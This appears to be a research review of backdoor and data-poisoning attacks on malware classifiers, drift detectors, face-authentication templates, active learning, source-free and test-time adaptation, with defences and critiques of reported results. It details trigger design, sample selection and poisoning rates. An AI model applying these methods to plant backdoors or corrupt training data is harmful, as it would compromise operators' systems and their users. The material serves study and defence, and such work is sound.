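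Security companies get training data from services where anyone can upload programs. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, showed how an attacker could exploit this with a clean-label backdoor. The attacker uploads harmless programs that contain a trigger, and antivirus engines correctly label them as harmless. The attacker later adds the same trigger to malware, which a classifier trained on those programs then classifies as harmless.

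Severi and colleagues tested Windows programs, PDFs and Android apps, with attackers whose access ranged from free use of the training data to no knowledge of the model's architecture. They report high success rates in several of these settings. A review, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), gives 2% as an example of the share an attacker would have to poison, even with only black-box access. Commercial classifiers train on tens to hundreds of millions of files, so if success depends on the share of poisoned files rather than their number, 2% would mean at least 200,000 uploads. The poison was hard to detect partly because harmless software is varied. Companies write their own programs and use different compilers, so an odd combination of features is often harmless.

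Attackers can also target automatic labelling. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack that adds a small inactive file to harmless Android apps, which makes antivirus engines flag them as malware. The tested classifiers ignored that file when they extracted features, so they learned from ordinary apps with the wrong label. Poisoning 1% of the training data reduced detection performance by 15% at low false-alarm rates. In some settings, five altered copies of a particular harmless app were enough to make a classifier flag that app. Anyone who can upload files to a scanning service could attempt this, so it is safe to assume that labels are correct only when the attacker cannot influence the people or systems that assign them.

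A drop in a malware classifier's performance after an update is weak evidence of an attack, because the classifier can also go wrong without one. Chen and colleagues describe DroidEvolver, a system that saved analysts' time by training on pseudo-labels for new apps. Later research found that this training quickly led the classifier to poison itself.

### Attacking a classifier and its drift detector together

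Some malware detection systems add a second model that scores how much each new file differs from the training data. An analyst reviews the highest-scoring files, and the operator retrains both models on the results. Malware has to get past both models to avoid detection. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examines how attacks on one model affect the other.

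The classifier was a small neural network, trained on about 22,300 Windows files in one set of tests and about 45,500 Android apps in another. In most tests, the drift detector picked the 500 most drifted files from a later month's 6,212 Windows files or 4,103 Android apps. An attack succeeded only if the classifier classified the malware as harmless and the malware's drift score would have kept it out of those 500.

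The attacker knew a tenth of the original training files and used them to build substitute models. To keep the malware working, the attacker could only increase feature values, and for Windows files could change only 17 of the 2,381 features. For evasion, Yang and colleagues computed one fixed change and applied it to all the malware. For poisoning, they used the same change as a trigger, adding it to harmless files that went into the retraining data with correct labels. They averaged the results over 30 runs.

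The figures below are the success rates, against the classifier alone, of changes designed on a substitute classifier. The Windows limits apply after each feature is scaled to the range 0 to 1.

| Limit on the change | Evasion of the unpoisoned classifier | Success after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, 0.25 | 77.7% | 85.5% (1,000 poisoned files) |
| Windows, 1 | 100% | 100% (1,000 poisoned files) |
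| Android, 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% (4,000 poisoned apps) |
| Android, 500 features | 98.9% | 99.98% (4,000 poisoned apps) |

At the larger limits, the change fooled the classifier without any poisoning, so neither the near-perfect rates in the last column nor the 100% success rate reached with 100 poisoned Windows files shows that a backdoor was needed. Poisoning clearly helped when the change was small, raising the success rate for Android apps by about 16 percentage points. However, with changes designed on one of the substitute autoencoders, the success rate at the smaller Windows limit was 78.5% without poisoning and 73.7% with it.

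The drift detectors made the attack less predictable. One of them, CADE, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each file to a short list of numbers and reconstructs the file from them. CADE trains this network to place files of the same class close together, and scores a new file by its distance from the class centres. When Yang and colleagues enlarged an already large change to the malware, it generally evaded the classifier more often, but its success against the classifier and CADE together could fall, because the malware no longer resembled anything in the training data and CADE flagged it. Success fell fastest for changes designed on a substitute classifier, whose objective does not include the distance from typical harmless files.

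The other detector, Transcendent, uses the distance from the boundary between the classes. A file far from the boundary on the harmless side therefore looks typical, even if it is not close to any real harmless file. Large changes that raised CADE's drift score could get past Transcendent. In the Windows tests, combined success was much higher when Transcendent used the classifier's internal features than when it used those of a separate autoencoder. A second check therefore seems to add less protection when it relies on the same features as the first.

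More poison could also make the combined attack less successful. Yang and colleagues explain that the autoencoder has to keep the poisoned files distinct enough to reconstruct them, but there is limited room around the centre of the harmless class, so the network moves files with the trigger further out. In one Windows test, the average distance of the triggered malware from that centre rose from 1.15 with 100 poisoned files to 2.33 with 1,000. With a larger autoencoder, the distance fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59, so the effect depends on the network. An attacker could also respond by using fewer poisoned files.

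The harmless files that carry the trigger must look strange enough for the detector to select them for retraining, while the malware that carries it later must not. Yang and colleagues assumed that every file added in retraining was poisoned, so they did not measure how often the detector would select poisoned files when real drift made other files look strange too. Real drift could also help the attacker. Malware escapes inspection if 500 other files look stranger, which would be more likely in a month when ordinary software had changed a lot.

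### Attacks that the defences caught

Lovisotto and colleagues proposed detecting their attack from the direction of template updates. They argued against an earlier method that discards updates when the template's average moves too quickly out of a surrounding sphere. Images of a person with a moustache can cluster far from images of the same person without one, so that method would reject a real change in appearance.

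A poisoned image has to move the template towards the attacker, so successive poisoned images should lie in similar directions. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences between the template's average and two successive updates, the detector computes

cos θ = (Δ₁ · Δ₂) / (|Δ₁| |Δ₂|),

which is close to 1 when the directions agree. If the value is too high, the system removes the suspicious images.

In tests that included more than 1.1 million legitimate updates, this defence caught over 99% of attacks by the second injection, when the system still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's images without glasses. It also rejected 5.4% to 7.9% of legitimate updates, depending on the network. This rose to 11.3% to 14.6% when the owner was wearing glasses or sunglasses, because glasses also shift images in a consistent direction. Rejecting an update does not lock the owner out, but it stops the template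 from adapting to the owner's new appearance.

These results are for systems that compare a face with the template's average. The detector needs two updates, which may be too late for a system that compares the face with the closest image, where one injection was often enough. The tests also compared consecutive poisoned images. On a real phone, the owner would probably unlock it many times between injections, and each unlock could add an image that pointed in another direction.

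Kravchik and colleagues also made poisoning harder in their tests. Halving the alarm threshold increased the number of poisoned samples needed and made many attacks fail. They could reduce the threshold to a quarter of its original value without any false alarms on the plant's data. Modelling 40 readings at a time instead of one lowered the detector's F1 score only from 0.846 to 0.824. On artificial signals, an attack that needed eight samples against one detector and five against another needed 62 against both together. The plant's data covers only seven days of normal operation, though, so it is weak evidence of how often a stricter threshold would reject a real change.

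The drift detector that Korycki and Krawczyk designed did much better than the five standard ones. It is a neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data, and it limits the influence of extreme examples and models noise separately. Accuracy did not fall sharply even when 25% of the labels were wrong. Without the two protective features, the network did only slightly better than the standard detectors. Korycki and Krawczyk's summary scores are hard to interpret, because a high score means a large loss of accuracy under their formula, but they treat high scores as good. The accuracy curves are clearer, but they come from tests with random wrong labels and artificial groups of examples. No attacker in these tests designed poison to get past this detector.

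Sethi and Kantardzic's framework takes likely attacks into account when the classifier is first designed, instead of treating every change as harmless. They report that, when evasion caused the drift, the framework detected changes that conventional methods with partial labels missed, and needed labels for less than 6% of the data on average.

Another approach is to retrain less often. Trident, the malware detector built by Saul and colleagues, combines an ordinary classifier with a language model and rules that the language model wrote about how malware behaves when it runs. Over a year of test data, its F1 score stayed at 0.975 without retraining, while the ordinary classifier's fell from 0.975 to 0.91. After deployment, poisoned uploads cannot alter a system that does not retrain, although attackers can still try to evade it. However, the test files dated from 2019 and 2020, so the language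 model, Gemini 3, may have learned about some of that malware in training. Trident might therefore perform less well against malware that is new to the language model.

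## Attacks on adaptation in rounds, with and without human labels

In active learning, annotators look at each selected image before the model trains on it, but Zhi and colleagues designed an attack, called ALA, that gets past them without changing any labels. The attacker has to get poisoned images selected for labelling and then make the model learn a backdoor from correct labels. Source-free adaptation has no annotators, so the attacker instead needs the model to give the poisoned images a useful pseudo-label, which may well be wrong.

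### Getting poisoned images selected

Suppose the attacker wants a model trained on CIFAR-10 to classify any image with a faint wave over it as a frog. In ALA, the attacker first ranks the unlabelled pool by the entropy of the current model's predictions. The attacker then looks at each image in ranked order and keeps the frogs until there are enough for the chosen poisoning rate. If a tenth of the images show frogs, the attacker has to look through about 500 to find 50.

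ALA then adds the wave to these images. Adding a trigger changes the model's prediction and can make the model more confident, which lowers the image's ranking. This seems to have happened on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, where entropy selection chose no images with a patch trigger in the first round. ALA therefore searches for slight changes in noise, blur, brightness or contrast that keep the model uncertain about the image with the trigger in place. It keeps the variant with the highest entropy and repeats the search from there.

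With the wave trigger on CIFAR-10 and a poisoning rate of 0.5%, entropy selection chose 23.8% of the untuned poisoned images in the first round. The initial ranking could explain most of this, because if the attacker's 50 frog images come from the 500 most uncertain images, about ten (20%) should already be among the 100 that the annotators label first. After 15 repetitions of the search, the first-round share rose to 89.4%. Random selection chose only 8.6% of the poisoned images over all ten rounds.

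The final attack success rate was 43.7% with entropy selection and 16.4% with random selection. Even a useless trigger would probably score about 10% on this measure, because it appears to include test images that already belong to the target class. Averaged over ten target classes, those make up a tenth of the test set. If the model assigns all of them to the target class, its success on images from other classes is

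(0.437 − 0.10) / 0.90 ≈ 37%

with entropy selection, and about 7% with random selection.

### How a correct label teaches a backdoor

An annotator correctly labels an image of a frog with a wave over it as a frog. Training then strengthens whatever features help the model predict that label. In the training data, the wave appears only on frogs, so it is a perfectly reliable clue.

A simplified version of a classifier's last layer shows how this works. The layer multiplies each feature by a weight for each class. Let *a* be the strength of the wave in an image and p the probability that the model gives to "frog". One training step on an image labelled as a frog changes the weight between the wave and the frog class by

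η(1 − p)a,

where η is the learning rate. Images without the wave have a = 0 and leave the weight unchanged, so ordinary frogs and lorries do nothing to undo the association.

The factor 1 − p makes uncertain images especially useful to the attacker. An image with p = 0.2 moves the weight 16 times as far as one with p = 0.95. Selecting images by entropy therefore favours those that have a large effect in training. In a real network the features change too, so the ratio would differ.

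The pool held only misclassified images, so p was below 0.5 for every frog before the attacker altered any of them. This may have made the backdoor easier to learn. In a more ordinary pool, the model would already recognise many of the frogs, so learning a new feature would reduce its error less.

### Half of the first batch

Zhi and colleagues built their pool from CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, so their percentages can easily be converted into numbers of images. The third column below is derived from their selection rates after 15 repetitions of the search. Besides entropy, they tested margin selection, which picks images whose two most likely classes have similar probabilities, and least-confidence selection, which picks images whose most likely class has a low probability.

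| Selection method | Poisoned images in the pool | Poisoned images labelled over ten rounds | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | 4 | 16.4% |
| Random | 100 | 9 | 19.9% |
| Margin | 50 | 18 | 30.0% |
| Margin | 100 | 27 | 38.1% |
| Entropy | 50 | 45 | 43.7% |
| Least confidence | 50 | 48 | 48.2% |
| Entropy | 100 | 74 | 48.1% |
| Least confidence | 100 | 82 | 52.2% |

Success rises quickly up to about 45 labelled images and slowly after that.

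Nearly all the poisoned images that entropy selection chose went into the first round. With 50 in the pool, about 45 of the first 100 images sent to annotators were poisoned, and all 45 were frogs. If the other 55 were spread evenly over the ten classes, they would include five or six more frogs, so frogs would make up about half the batch. A random batch from ten equal classes would contain ten frogs on average, with a standard deviation of 3. With 100 poisoned images in the pool, about 73 of the first 100 would be poisoned.

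An annotator might not notice the attack, because people often label images one at a time and several may share a batch. Each would see many frogs and label them correctly. The wave might be easier to spot. Zhi and colleagues describe it as indistinguishable to humans, but give its amplitude as 50, about a fifth of the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Dozens of images with the same stripes could look suspicious, although the noise and fog already in the pool might hide the stripes. The experiments do not settle this, because they used the dataset's labels instead of human annotators.

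Counting the labels by class would immediately show the excess of frogs. The operator would still have to decide whether an attack had caused it, since selecting uncertain images often produces uneven batches anyway. A carmaker adapting a model to Poland might get a batch full of one Polish sign because the model had never seen its design. Some signs are also much more common than others. This check would work best for an operator with records of earlier batches to compare.

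The operator could also limit how many images of each class go into training. If such a limit let through 18 of the poisoned images, the attack would still succeed about 30% of the time, judging by the table. The limit would also discard correctly labelled images of a sign that the model might need to learn.

### Where the 94% comes from

Zhi and colleagues' abstract reports success rates of up to 94%, a figure from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with the wave trigger and a poisoning rate of 1.0%. The table gives success rates for the wave trigger after 15 repetitions. For the last column, the researchers forced all the poisoned images into the first round.

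| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Random selection | Entropy selection | All poison labelled in round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 16.4% | 43.7% | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0% | 19.9% | 48.1% | 60.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.5% | 18.1% | 29.0% | 33.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.0% | 21.6% | 34.2% | 31.5% |
| SVHN | 0.5% | 64.6% | 93.0% | 91.6% |
| SVHN | 1.0% | 84.4% | 94.0% | 94.3% |

In the setting that produced the 94%, random selection reached 84.4%, so exploiting the acquisition function added only about ten percentage points. The CIFAR-10 results are better evidence that manipulating the selection matters, even though the success rates there are about half as high.

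Random selection may do so well on SVHN because a few poisoned images are enough to teach the model the wave trigger. The wave may also fool a house-number classifier without any poisoning, as large changes to malware did in tests by Yang and colleagues. Testing the same trigger on a model adapted to clean data would help distinguish these explanations, but the tables of success rates do not include that test.

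The SVHN results are also noisy. Tuning an image for entropy should make little difference when selection is random, yet at the 0.5% rate, attack success under random selection ranged from 51.1% to 74.0% across the four levels of tuning. Each figure is an average over ten target classes, with three runs per class. The SVHN selection rates at 0.5% also seem to contain a copying error, since those for the wave and the patch are identical in every cell. This doesn't affect the CIFAR-10 figures.

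The patch trigger largely failed. On SVHN its success rate stayed at about 10% in every condition, even with all the poison forced into the first round, so it probably had no effect. On CIFAR-10 its success rate reached 25.0% with entropy selection at the lower poisoning rate and 33.8% at the higher one.

On CIFAR-10 at the lower rate, entropy selection chose 81% of the images with the patch, but the attack's success rate was less than half the 55.1% that the researchers got by forcing all of them in. Selection alone therefore does not explain the weak results. The blur and noise added to raise entropy may also have made the patch harder to learn, so attackers may face a trade-off between getting an image selected and keeping its trigger effective.

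### What limits the attack on active learning

Images tuned on one model lost their advantage on another, even when the two models differed only in their random starting values. Standard techniques for transferring attacks did not help. Zhi and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy can be uncertain about different images.

However, the attacker may not need continuous access to the deployed model, because the tuning matters mainly in the first round, before the model has changed. If the operator starts from a public model, a grey-box attacker who knows only that version knows enough for the first round.

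Poisoned images that are not selected in the first round are rarely selected later. With margin selection and 50 poisoned images, annotators labelled 16 in the first round and only one or two more over the remaining nine. Random selection would have picked about three of those left over. Retraining changes which images the model is uncertain about, so holding new images back until after the next update might weaken the attack. The leftover images were also those the tuning had helped least, which could explain part of the result.

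Margin selection resisted the attack better because ALA tuned the images to have high entropy. With three classes, a prediction of (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) has an entropy of 1.04, and (0.50, 0.50, 0) has 0.69. Margin selection would still pick the second prediction over the first, because its top two classes are tied. It is unlikely to protect an operator for long, since an attacker who knew the acquisition function could tune the images for it instead.

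Mendez (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning*, found further evidence that selection is an obstacle. Attacks that poisoned images after the model had selected them consistently did better than attacks that poisoned them before. Mendez notes that attackers usually have no control over images already selected, so the more successful attacks are less realistic.

The thesis reports success rates above 95% with 1% poisoned data on simple datasets such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 and ResNets, a widely used family of deeper networks, were more resistant. In clean-label attacks, success depended heavily on how many poisoned images entered each round. The attack often had little effect when images of the target class were rarely chosen for labelling.

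The CIFAR-10 results are worrying if an attacker has the near-insider access that ALA requires, because checking accuracy would not reveal the attack. Models adapted with entropy selection classified 55.2% of the clean shifted images correctly after the 0.5% wave attack, compared with 55.0% without poison. Both figures were measured on the pool itself, including images the model had trained on.

### Missing labels and ambiguous data

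People tend to review unlabelled data less carefully than labelled data. In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Carlini (2021) argues that this is unavoidable, because people use unlabelled data to avoid reviewing it. In semi-supervised learning, a model trains on a small labelled set and a much larger unlabelled one. Carlini manipulated such models by adding malicious unlabelled examples that made up 0.1% of the dataset.

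The absence of labels also makes it easier for poison to destroy a model's accuracy. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, in *On the Effectiveness of Poisoning against Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, first explain why this is hard when training and test data come from the same distribution. Suppose the attacker adds poison equal to a fraction ρ of the clean data. A model's error on the mixture is then

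e_mixed = (e_clean + ρ e_poison) / (1 + ρ).

The error on the poison cannot be negative, so

e_clean ≤ (1 + ρ) e_mixed.

If 10% of the data is poisoned and the error on the mixture is 5%, the error on the clean data is at most 5.5%. Mehra and colleagues give a looser limit, in which the two error rates differ by at most ρ, the poisoned fraction. In their tests on digits, 10% poison lowered accuracy by roughly 3%.

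The limit applies to error over the whole distribution, so a model that has only memorised a small training set could do worse. It also gives no protection against backdoors. Images with the trigger are very rare in clean data, so a model can get all of them wrong with almost no effect on e_clean.

The guarantee fails when the model has to work on a different distribution. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the operator trains on labelled old data and unlabelled new data together. Many methods try to make the features of the two sets look alike, so that a classifier trained on the old data also works on the new. A longer paper by the same group, *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (2021), proves a lower bound on the resulting error, which in simplified form is

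error on new data ≥ label mismatch − error on old data − difference between the feature distributions.

Label mismatch is how often the same features have different correct labels in the old and new data. The operator can estimate the other two terms on the right and train the model to reduce them. Even if both reach zero, the error on new data is at least as large as the label mismatch, which nobody can measure without labels for the new data.

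Mehra and colleagues illustrate this with clusters of points. In one case, the method can line up the new clusters with the old classes in two ways that fit the available data equally well, but one gives accurate predictions and the other gives bad ones. A small amount of false information about the new labels could determine which one the method picks.

To exploit this, they added mislabelled images to the old, labelled data, equal in number to 10% of the new dataset. Each digit was labelled as the next one up. One of the methods they attacked was DANN, which trains the features so that a second network cannot tell old images from new ones. When DANN adapted from photographed house numbers to handwritten digits, its accuracy was 78.1% without poison. Mislabelled house numbers lowered this only to 70.3%, because correctly labelled house numbers greatly outnumbered them. Mislabelled handwritten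 digits lowered it to 1.5%.

Random guessing would have been right about 10% of the time, so a model with 1.5% accuracy had learned the attacker's labels. The poisoned images were the only labelled handwriting it was trained on, and no correct label contradicted them. In active learning, annotators would correctly label other handwritten digits, which should make this kind of attack much harder.

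The damage was smaller when the model started with features learned from ImageNet. On Office-31, a set of pictures of office objects, DANN's accuracy fell from 96.1% to 76.4% when the model adapted from one type of camera image to another. It fell further, from 64.7% to 17.6%, when the model adapted from one of those camera sets to product pictures from Amazon.

Pseudo-labels could help or harm the model in these experiments. In another attack, Mehra and colleagues faintly mixed new images into old ones and mislabelled the results. They tested this on CDAN, which uses the classifier's predictions when it aligns the two datasets. When adapting from one set of handwritten digits to another, CDAN kept 88.7% accuracy at the strongest mixture, while DANN fell to 39.3%. When CDAN adapted to digits on coloured backgrounds, a weaker mixture reduced its accuracy from 73.9% to 7.4%. The researchers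 explain that correct pseudo-labels reinforce the right alignment until enough of them are wrong to reinforce the wrong one.

Most of these attacks required wrong labels in the old dataset, which someone who can only submit new, unlabelled images could not supply. The researchers also ran a small clean-label test, using only the digits 3 and 8 and 1% poison, that aimed to make the model misclassify one chosen image. When they allowed only small changes, poison made from new images worked better than poison made from old ones. Source-free adaptation does not use the old dataset, so an attacker can only poison the new images.

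### When the model labels the poison

SHOT gives each image the pseudo-label of the class whose average features are closest to the image's own. Suppose that, on one feature, the average mug has a value of 0 and the average alarm clock a value of 10. A mug with a value of 4 gets the correct pseudo-label. If an attacker adds a trigger that raises the value by 2, the mug moves to 6 and gets the pseudo-label "alarm clock". A person would still see a mug, but SHOT trains the model to be more confident that the image shows an alarm clock.

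Captured images can change the labels of other images. In an invented example with 80 real clocks at 10 and 20 triggered mugs at 6, the clock average falls to 9.2, and the boundary between the classes moves from 5 to 4.6. An untouched mug at 4.8 would then get the wrong label too. The example ignores SHOT's weighting of the images, which does not change the direction of the effect.

In *Can We Trust the Unlabeled Target Data?* (2024), Sheng, Liang and colleagues tested whether attackers could build backdoors in this way. Their attacker supplies the new dataset but cannot see the model's parameters and does not know which adaptation method the operator will use. The researchers tested two triggers that cover the whole image, since the random cropping and other alterations used in training can weaken or remove a small patch. The blended trigger is a faint picture of Hello Kitty. The perturbation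 trigger is a pattern computed on a substitute model to push most images towards the target class, so it can directly help to get images pseudo-labelled as that class.

The attacker also has to choose which images to poison. An attacker who has the true labels poisons images from the target class, which resembles a clean-label attack. An attacker who has only the original model's predictions poisons the images that the model assigns to the target class, even if the prediction is wrong. The attacker then adds half that number from the remaining images, choosing those to which the model gives the highest probability of belonging to that class.

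Attacks often worked better when the attacker chose images to poison by the model's predictions rather than by their true labels. With the blended trigger and SHOT, the average success rate on Office-31 was 75.9% with predictions and 49.3% with true labels. If the target class is "alarm clock" and the attacker poisons a real alarm clock that the model has pseudo-labelled "mug", training connects the trigger with mugs. Choosing by prediction avoids many such cases and also yields more poisoned images, so the comparison does not separate the two effects.

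The gain did not appear everywhere. NRC, another source-free method, encourages images with similar features to have the same predictions. On Office-31 with the blended trigger, the attack's success rate against NRC averaged 48.6% when the attacker used predictions and 50.6% with true labels.

Clean accuracy was again a poor indicator of the attack. On DomainNet, a larger set of photographs, drawings and paintings, the perturbation trigger reached an average success rate of 30.0% against SHOT, while clean accuracy fell only from 80.0% to 79.2%.

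Success varied widely with the type of shift. On OfficeHome, which has 65 classes of everyday objects, the perturbation trigger succeeded 44.7% of the time when SHOT adapted from art to clip art, but only 2.1% when it adapted from photographs to art. Sheng and colleagues attacked only one target class in each dataset, and their averages might change considerably with another target, since Zhi and colleagues found large differences between target classes in active learning.

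Older triggers, including the wave and a pattern in the image corners, failed on most tasks. The wave had a success rate of 27.6% on one task, which was chosen because the wave worked well there. Human labels may therefore help an attacker who uses a wave trigger, because the labels reliably connect the trigger to the target class.

The attacker in these tests also controls a larger part of the data than the poisoning rate suggests. On OfficeHome, one class makes up about 1.5% of the images if the classes are equal in size, and adding half as many again brings the total to 2.3%. But the attacker can poison every image available for the target class. In the CIFAR-10 tests of ALA, the 50 poisoned frog images were only about 5% of the frog images in the pool. Control over a whole class is plausible for a company that sells a finished collection of Polish road images, but much less so for one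 of many people who upload photographs.

### Two defences for source-free adaptation

Sheng and colleagues doubted that an operator could pick out the poisoned images amid a real shift. Their first defence, MixAdapt, instead spreads the trigger across other classes. It estimates which parts of each image matter least to the original model's prediction and treats them as background. It then mixes in the background of another image:

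new image = (1 − ωm) × own image + ωm′ × other image.

Here m and m′ are close to 1 in each image's background and close to 0 on its main object, and ω sets the strength of the mixing. With ω = 0.3, a background pixel keeps 70% of its own value and gains 30% of the other image's. If the other image has a trigger, mixing adds a faint copy of it to an image that probably belongs to a different class, so the trigger becomes a less reliable sign of the target class. But the poisoned image keeps most of its own trigger, so the defence weakens the association without removing it.

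The next table gives average success rates for attacks that chose images by the model's predictions.

| Trigger and adaptation method | Office-31, undefended | Office-31, MixAdapt | OfficeHome, undefended | OfficeHome, MixAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended, SHOT | 75.9% | 35.5% | 29.7% | 9.9% |
| Perturbation, SHOT | 60.3% | 29.6% | 23.4% | 3.6% |
| Perturbation, NRC | 45.3% | 20.2% | 22.3% | 8.3% |

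MixAdapt greatly reduced the attacks' success rate on OfficeHome, where it lowered SHOT's accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points. On Office-31, the attacks still worked between a fifth and a third of the time, or slightly more. Mixing whole images instead of just backgrounds also weakened the backdoor but harmed adaptation more. With NRC on OfficeHome, it reduced accuracy from 69.7% to 61.7%, compared with 66.8% for MixAdapt.

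Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data*, proposed a different defence, DiffAdapt. It gives less weight to images whose predictions hardly change when it adds noise, and it doubles the computation needed for adaptation. The idea makes sense if a trigger dominates a prediction so strongly that noise cannot change it. But the prediction for a clear picture of a familiar object may also hardly change, so DiffAdapt probably reduces the influence of some of the most reliable clean images.

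DiffAdapt barely helped against the blended trigger on OfficeHome, lowering the success rate from 80.8% to 69.6%. The undefended rate is far above the roughly 30% in the 2024 version, so the results for the two defences are not directly comparable. An operator facing the stronger attack would use twice the resources for adaptation, and the trigger would still usually work on the resulting model.

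## Attacks on models that update with every batch of inputs

Test-time adaptation leaves an operator almost no time to inspect the data, because the model updates on each batch while answering it. An operator who collects images of Polish signs before retraining has time to inspect them. If several users share a model that adapts at test time, an attacker can spoil other users' results just by submitting images.

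### How one input affects another

Tent gives an attacker two channels. The faster one is the batch statistics. Tent's normalisation layers convert each activation x into z = (x − μ) / σ, using the mean and standard deviation of the current batch, so every image in the batch affects every other image's z. (Large language models generally normalise each input separately, so they lack this channel.)

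Take a batch of 200 in which 190 ordinary inputs have activations with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ten malicious inputs have an activation of 10. The statistics become

μ = (190 × 0 + 10 × 10) / 200 = 0.5

σ = √((190 × 1 + 10 × 100) / 200 − 0.5²) ≈ 2.39.

Without the attack, an ordinary activation of 1 would stay at 1. The layer now turns it into (1 − 0.5) / 2.39 ≈ 0.21, and turns −1 into −0.63. The gap between the two shrinks from 2 to 0.84, which makes them harder for later layers to tell apart. Even a single malicious input among 199 ordinary ones would reduce the 1 to 0.78.

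Tent computes μ and σ afresh for each batch, so this effect ends when the batch does. The slower channel, the gradient step, can last longer. For a batch of B inputs and a learning rate η, Tent calculates the average entropy

L = (1/B) Σ H(xᵢ)

and then adjusts each layer's scale γ and shift β:

γ ← γ − η ∂L/∂γ and β ← β − η ∂L/∂β.

The next batch starts from the new γ and β, so a malicious input can affect people who submit images after the attacker has left. Later updates may reverse the change, but nothing in Tent restores the old values.

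Each input supplies one of the B terms in L, but some terms pull much harder than others. In a model with two classes, the strength of an input's pull on its own prediction is

p(1 − p) log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability of the likelier class. The pull is 0.05 when p is 0.99, and it peaks at 0.22 when p is about 0.82. It falls to zero at an exact tie, but the slightest lean either way gives entropy minimisation something to enlarge. Moderately uncertain images therefore have more influence than images the model already classifies confidently.

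### DIA and the single batch

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, designed the Distribution Invading Attack (DIA) mainly to make a model misclassify one chosen image in a batch. Their attacker knows the model's current weights and can read everyone else's inputs in that batch, as a malicious insider might. The attacker adjusts the malicious images to minimise

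−log p(t | v, θ′),

where v is the victim's image, t is the wrong class that the attacker wants, and θ′ is the model after it has adapted to the whole batch.

To calculate θ′ exactly, the attacker would have to simulate the gradient step after every change to an image. Wu and colleagues mostly skipped this simulation and attacked through the batch statistics alone, which worked about as well or better. This also meant the attacker did not need to know which adaptation method the operator used, provided the method recalculated the statistics.

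These are the success rates against Tent with batches of 200.

| Malicious inputs | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | not reported | not reported | 75.7% |
| 10 | 23.2% | 26.4% | 98.7% |
| 20 | 45.7% | 72.8% | 100% |
| 40 | 83.9% | 100% | not reported |

CIFAR-100-C is the version of CIFAR-10-C with 100 classes. The attack needed far fewer images on ImageNet-C, but the network there was also larger, so the table does not separate the effects of the data and the model.

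The attacker could give the malicious images any pixel values, so some might have looked odd to a person. When changes were limited to 8/255 of the brightness scale, which is almost invisible, the attack needed 32 malicious images per batch to reach a success rate of nearly 100% on ImageNet-C. Wu and colleagues also disguised the malicious changes as weather. When the ordinary images all showed artificial snow, 20 images with specially designed snow succeeded in 68% of attempts against Tent. A filter for unusual images would have had difficulty detecting these disguised attacks.

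DIA can also lower accuracy across the rest of the batch. On ImageNet-C, 20 malicious images in a batch raised Tent's error on the other images from 45.5% to 75.0%.

The attack can still work without full insider access. In one test, the attacker could not read other users' inputs and used training images with similar noise as stand-ins. Success against Tent fell from 92% to 52% with five malicious images, but only from 100% to 92% with ten. It stayed at 92% when the attacker also did not know which batch the victim's image would join and had to spread malicious images across all of them. These percentages appear to come from only 25 attempts each, with one kind of noise, and the attacker still knew the model's current weights.

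### TePA and the order of inputs

*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) presents TePA, an attack method that assumes the attacker has no access to the model's weights or answers. The attacker does know which adaptation method the service uses and has images similar to the model's training data. With these, the attacker trains a surrogate, a separate model that stands in for the real one. Against Tent, the attacker alters images to make the surrogate as uncertain as possible, then submits them in the hope that the real model will be uncertain too.

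The attack worked even though the surrogate had a different architecture and was trained on different photographs, but it required many poisoned images. After 40 batches consisting entirely of poisoned images, 8,000 in all, a Tent model's accuracy fell by 12.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog and by 15.2 points on those with reduced contrast.

The paper's best-known result, a fall in accuracy from 76.2% to 41.8% after just ten poisoned images, comes from a different method called DUA. The poison was ordinary random noise, which the attacker could make without a surrogate. DUA adapts to one image at a time and keeps a running average of the batch statistics,

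new average = (1 − m) × old average + m × current value,

where m starts at about 0.1 and declines towards 0.005. With the settings that Cong and colleagues used, the first ten images determine more than half of the running average. An attacker who arrives first therefore has an unusually large influence.

Once m has settled at 0.005, the latest 500 images account for 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92% of the average, regardless of who sent them. This fits the experiments, in which accuracy on blurred images was 44.4% when 500 poisoned images followed 500 clean ones, but 66.2% when the poisoned images came first. The unadapted model's accuracy was 58.1%.

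Cong and colleagues found that all four adaptation methods they tested recovered after enough clean inputs, though they point out that a temporary failure could still cause an accident. When they mixed poison with clean data at a poisoning rate of 20%, Tent lost 2.9 points on undamaged images and 11.6 on low-contrast ones.

### A more realistic attacker

Su and colleagues argue that this early work overstated the risk because it gave attackers too much freedom. They propose that a realistic attacker

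- knows the starting model but not its current weights,
- cannot see other users' inputs,
- attacks while adaptation is under way, not before it starts, and
- has a limited budget, to which every query counts, and cannot take over the whole stream of inputs.

DIA fails the first two conditions. Su and colleagues say TePA fails the third. This is true of its main tests, but they overlook the tests that mixed poison with clean data.

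Their own attacker starts with a copy of the initial model as a surrogate. After each submission, the attacker trains the surrogate to match the probabilities the service returned, so that the surrogate keeps up as the real model changes. The attacker then uses the surrogate to design the next poisoned images. An extra term in the objective keeps the images' internal features statistically close to those of clean images. Without this term, the network processes poisoned images so differently from clean ones that what it learns from the poison has less effect on its predictions for clean images.

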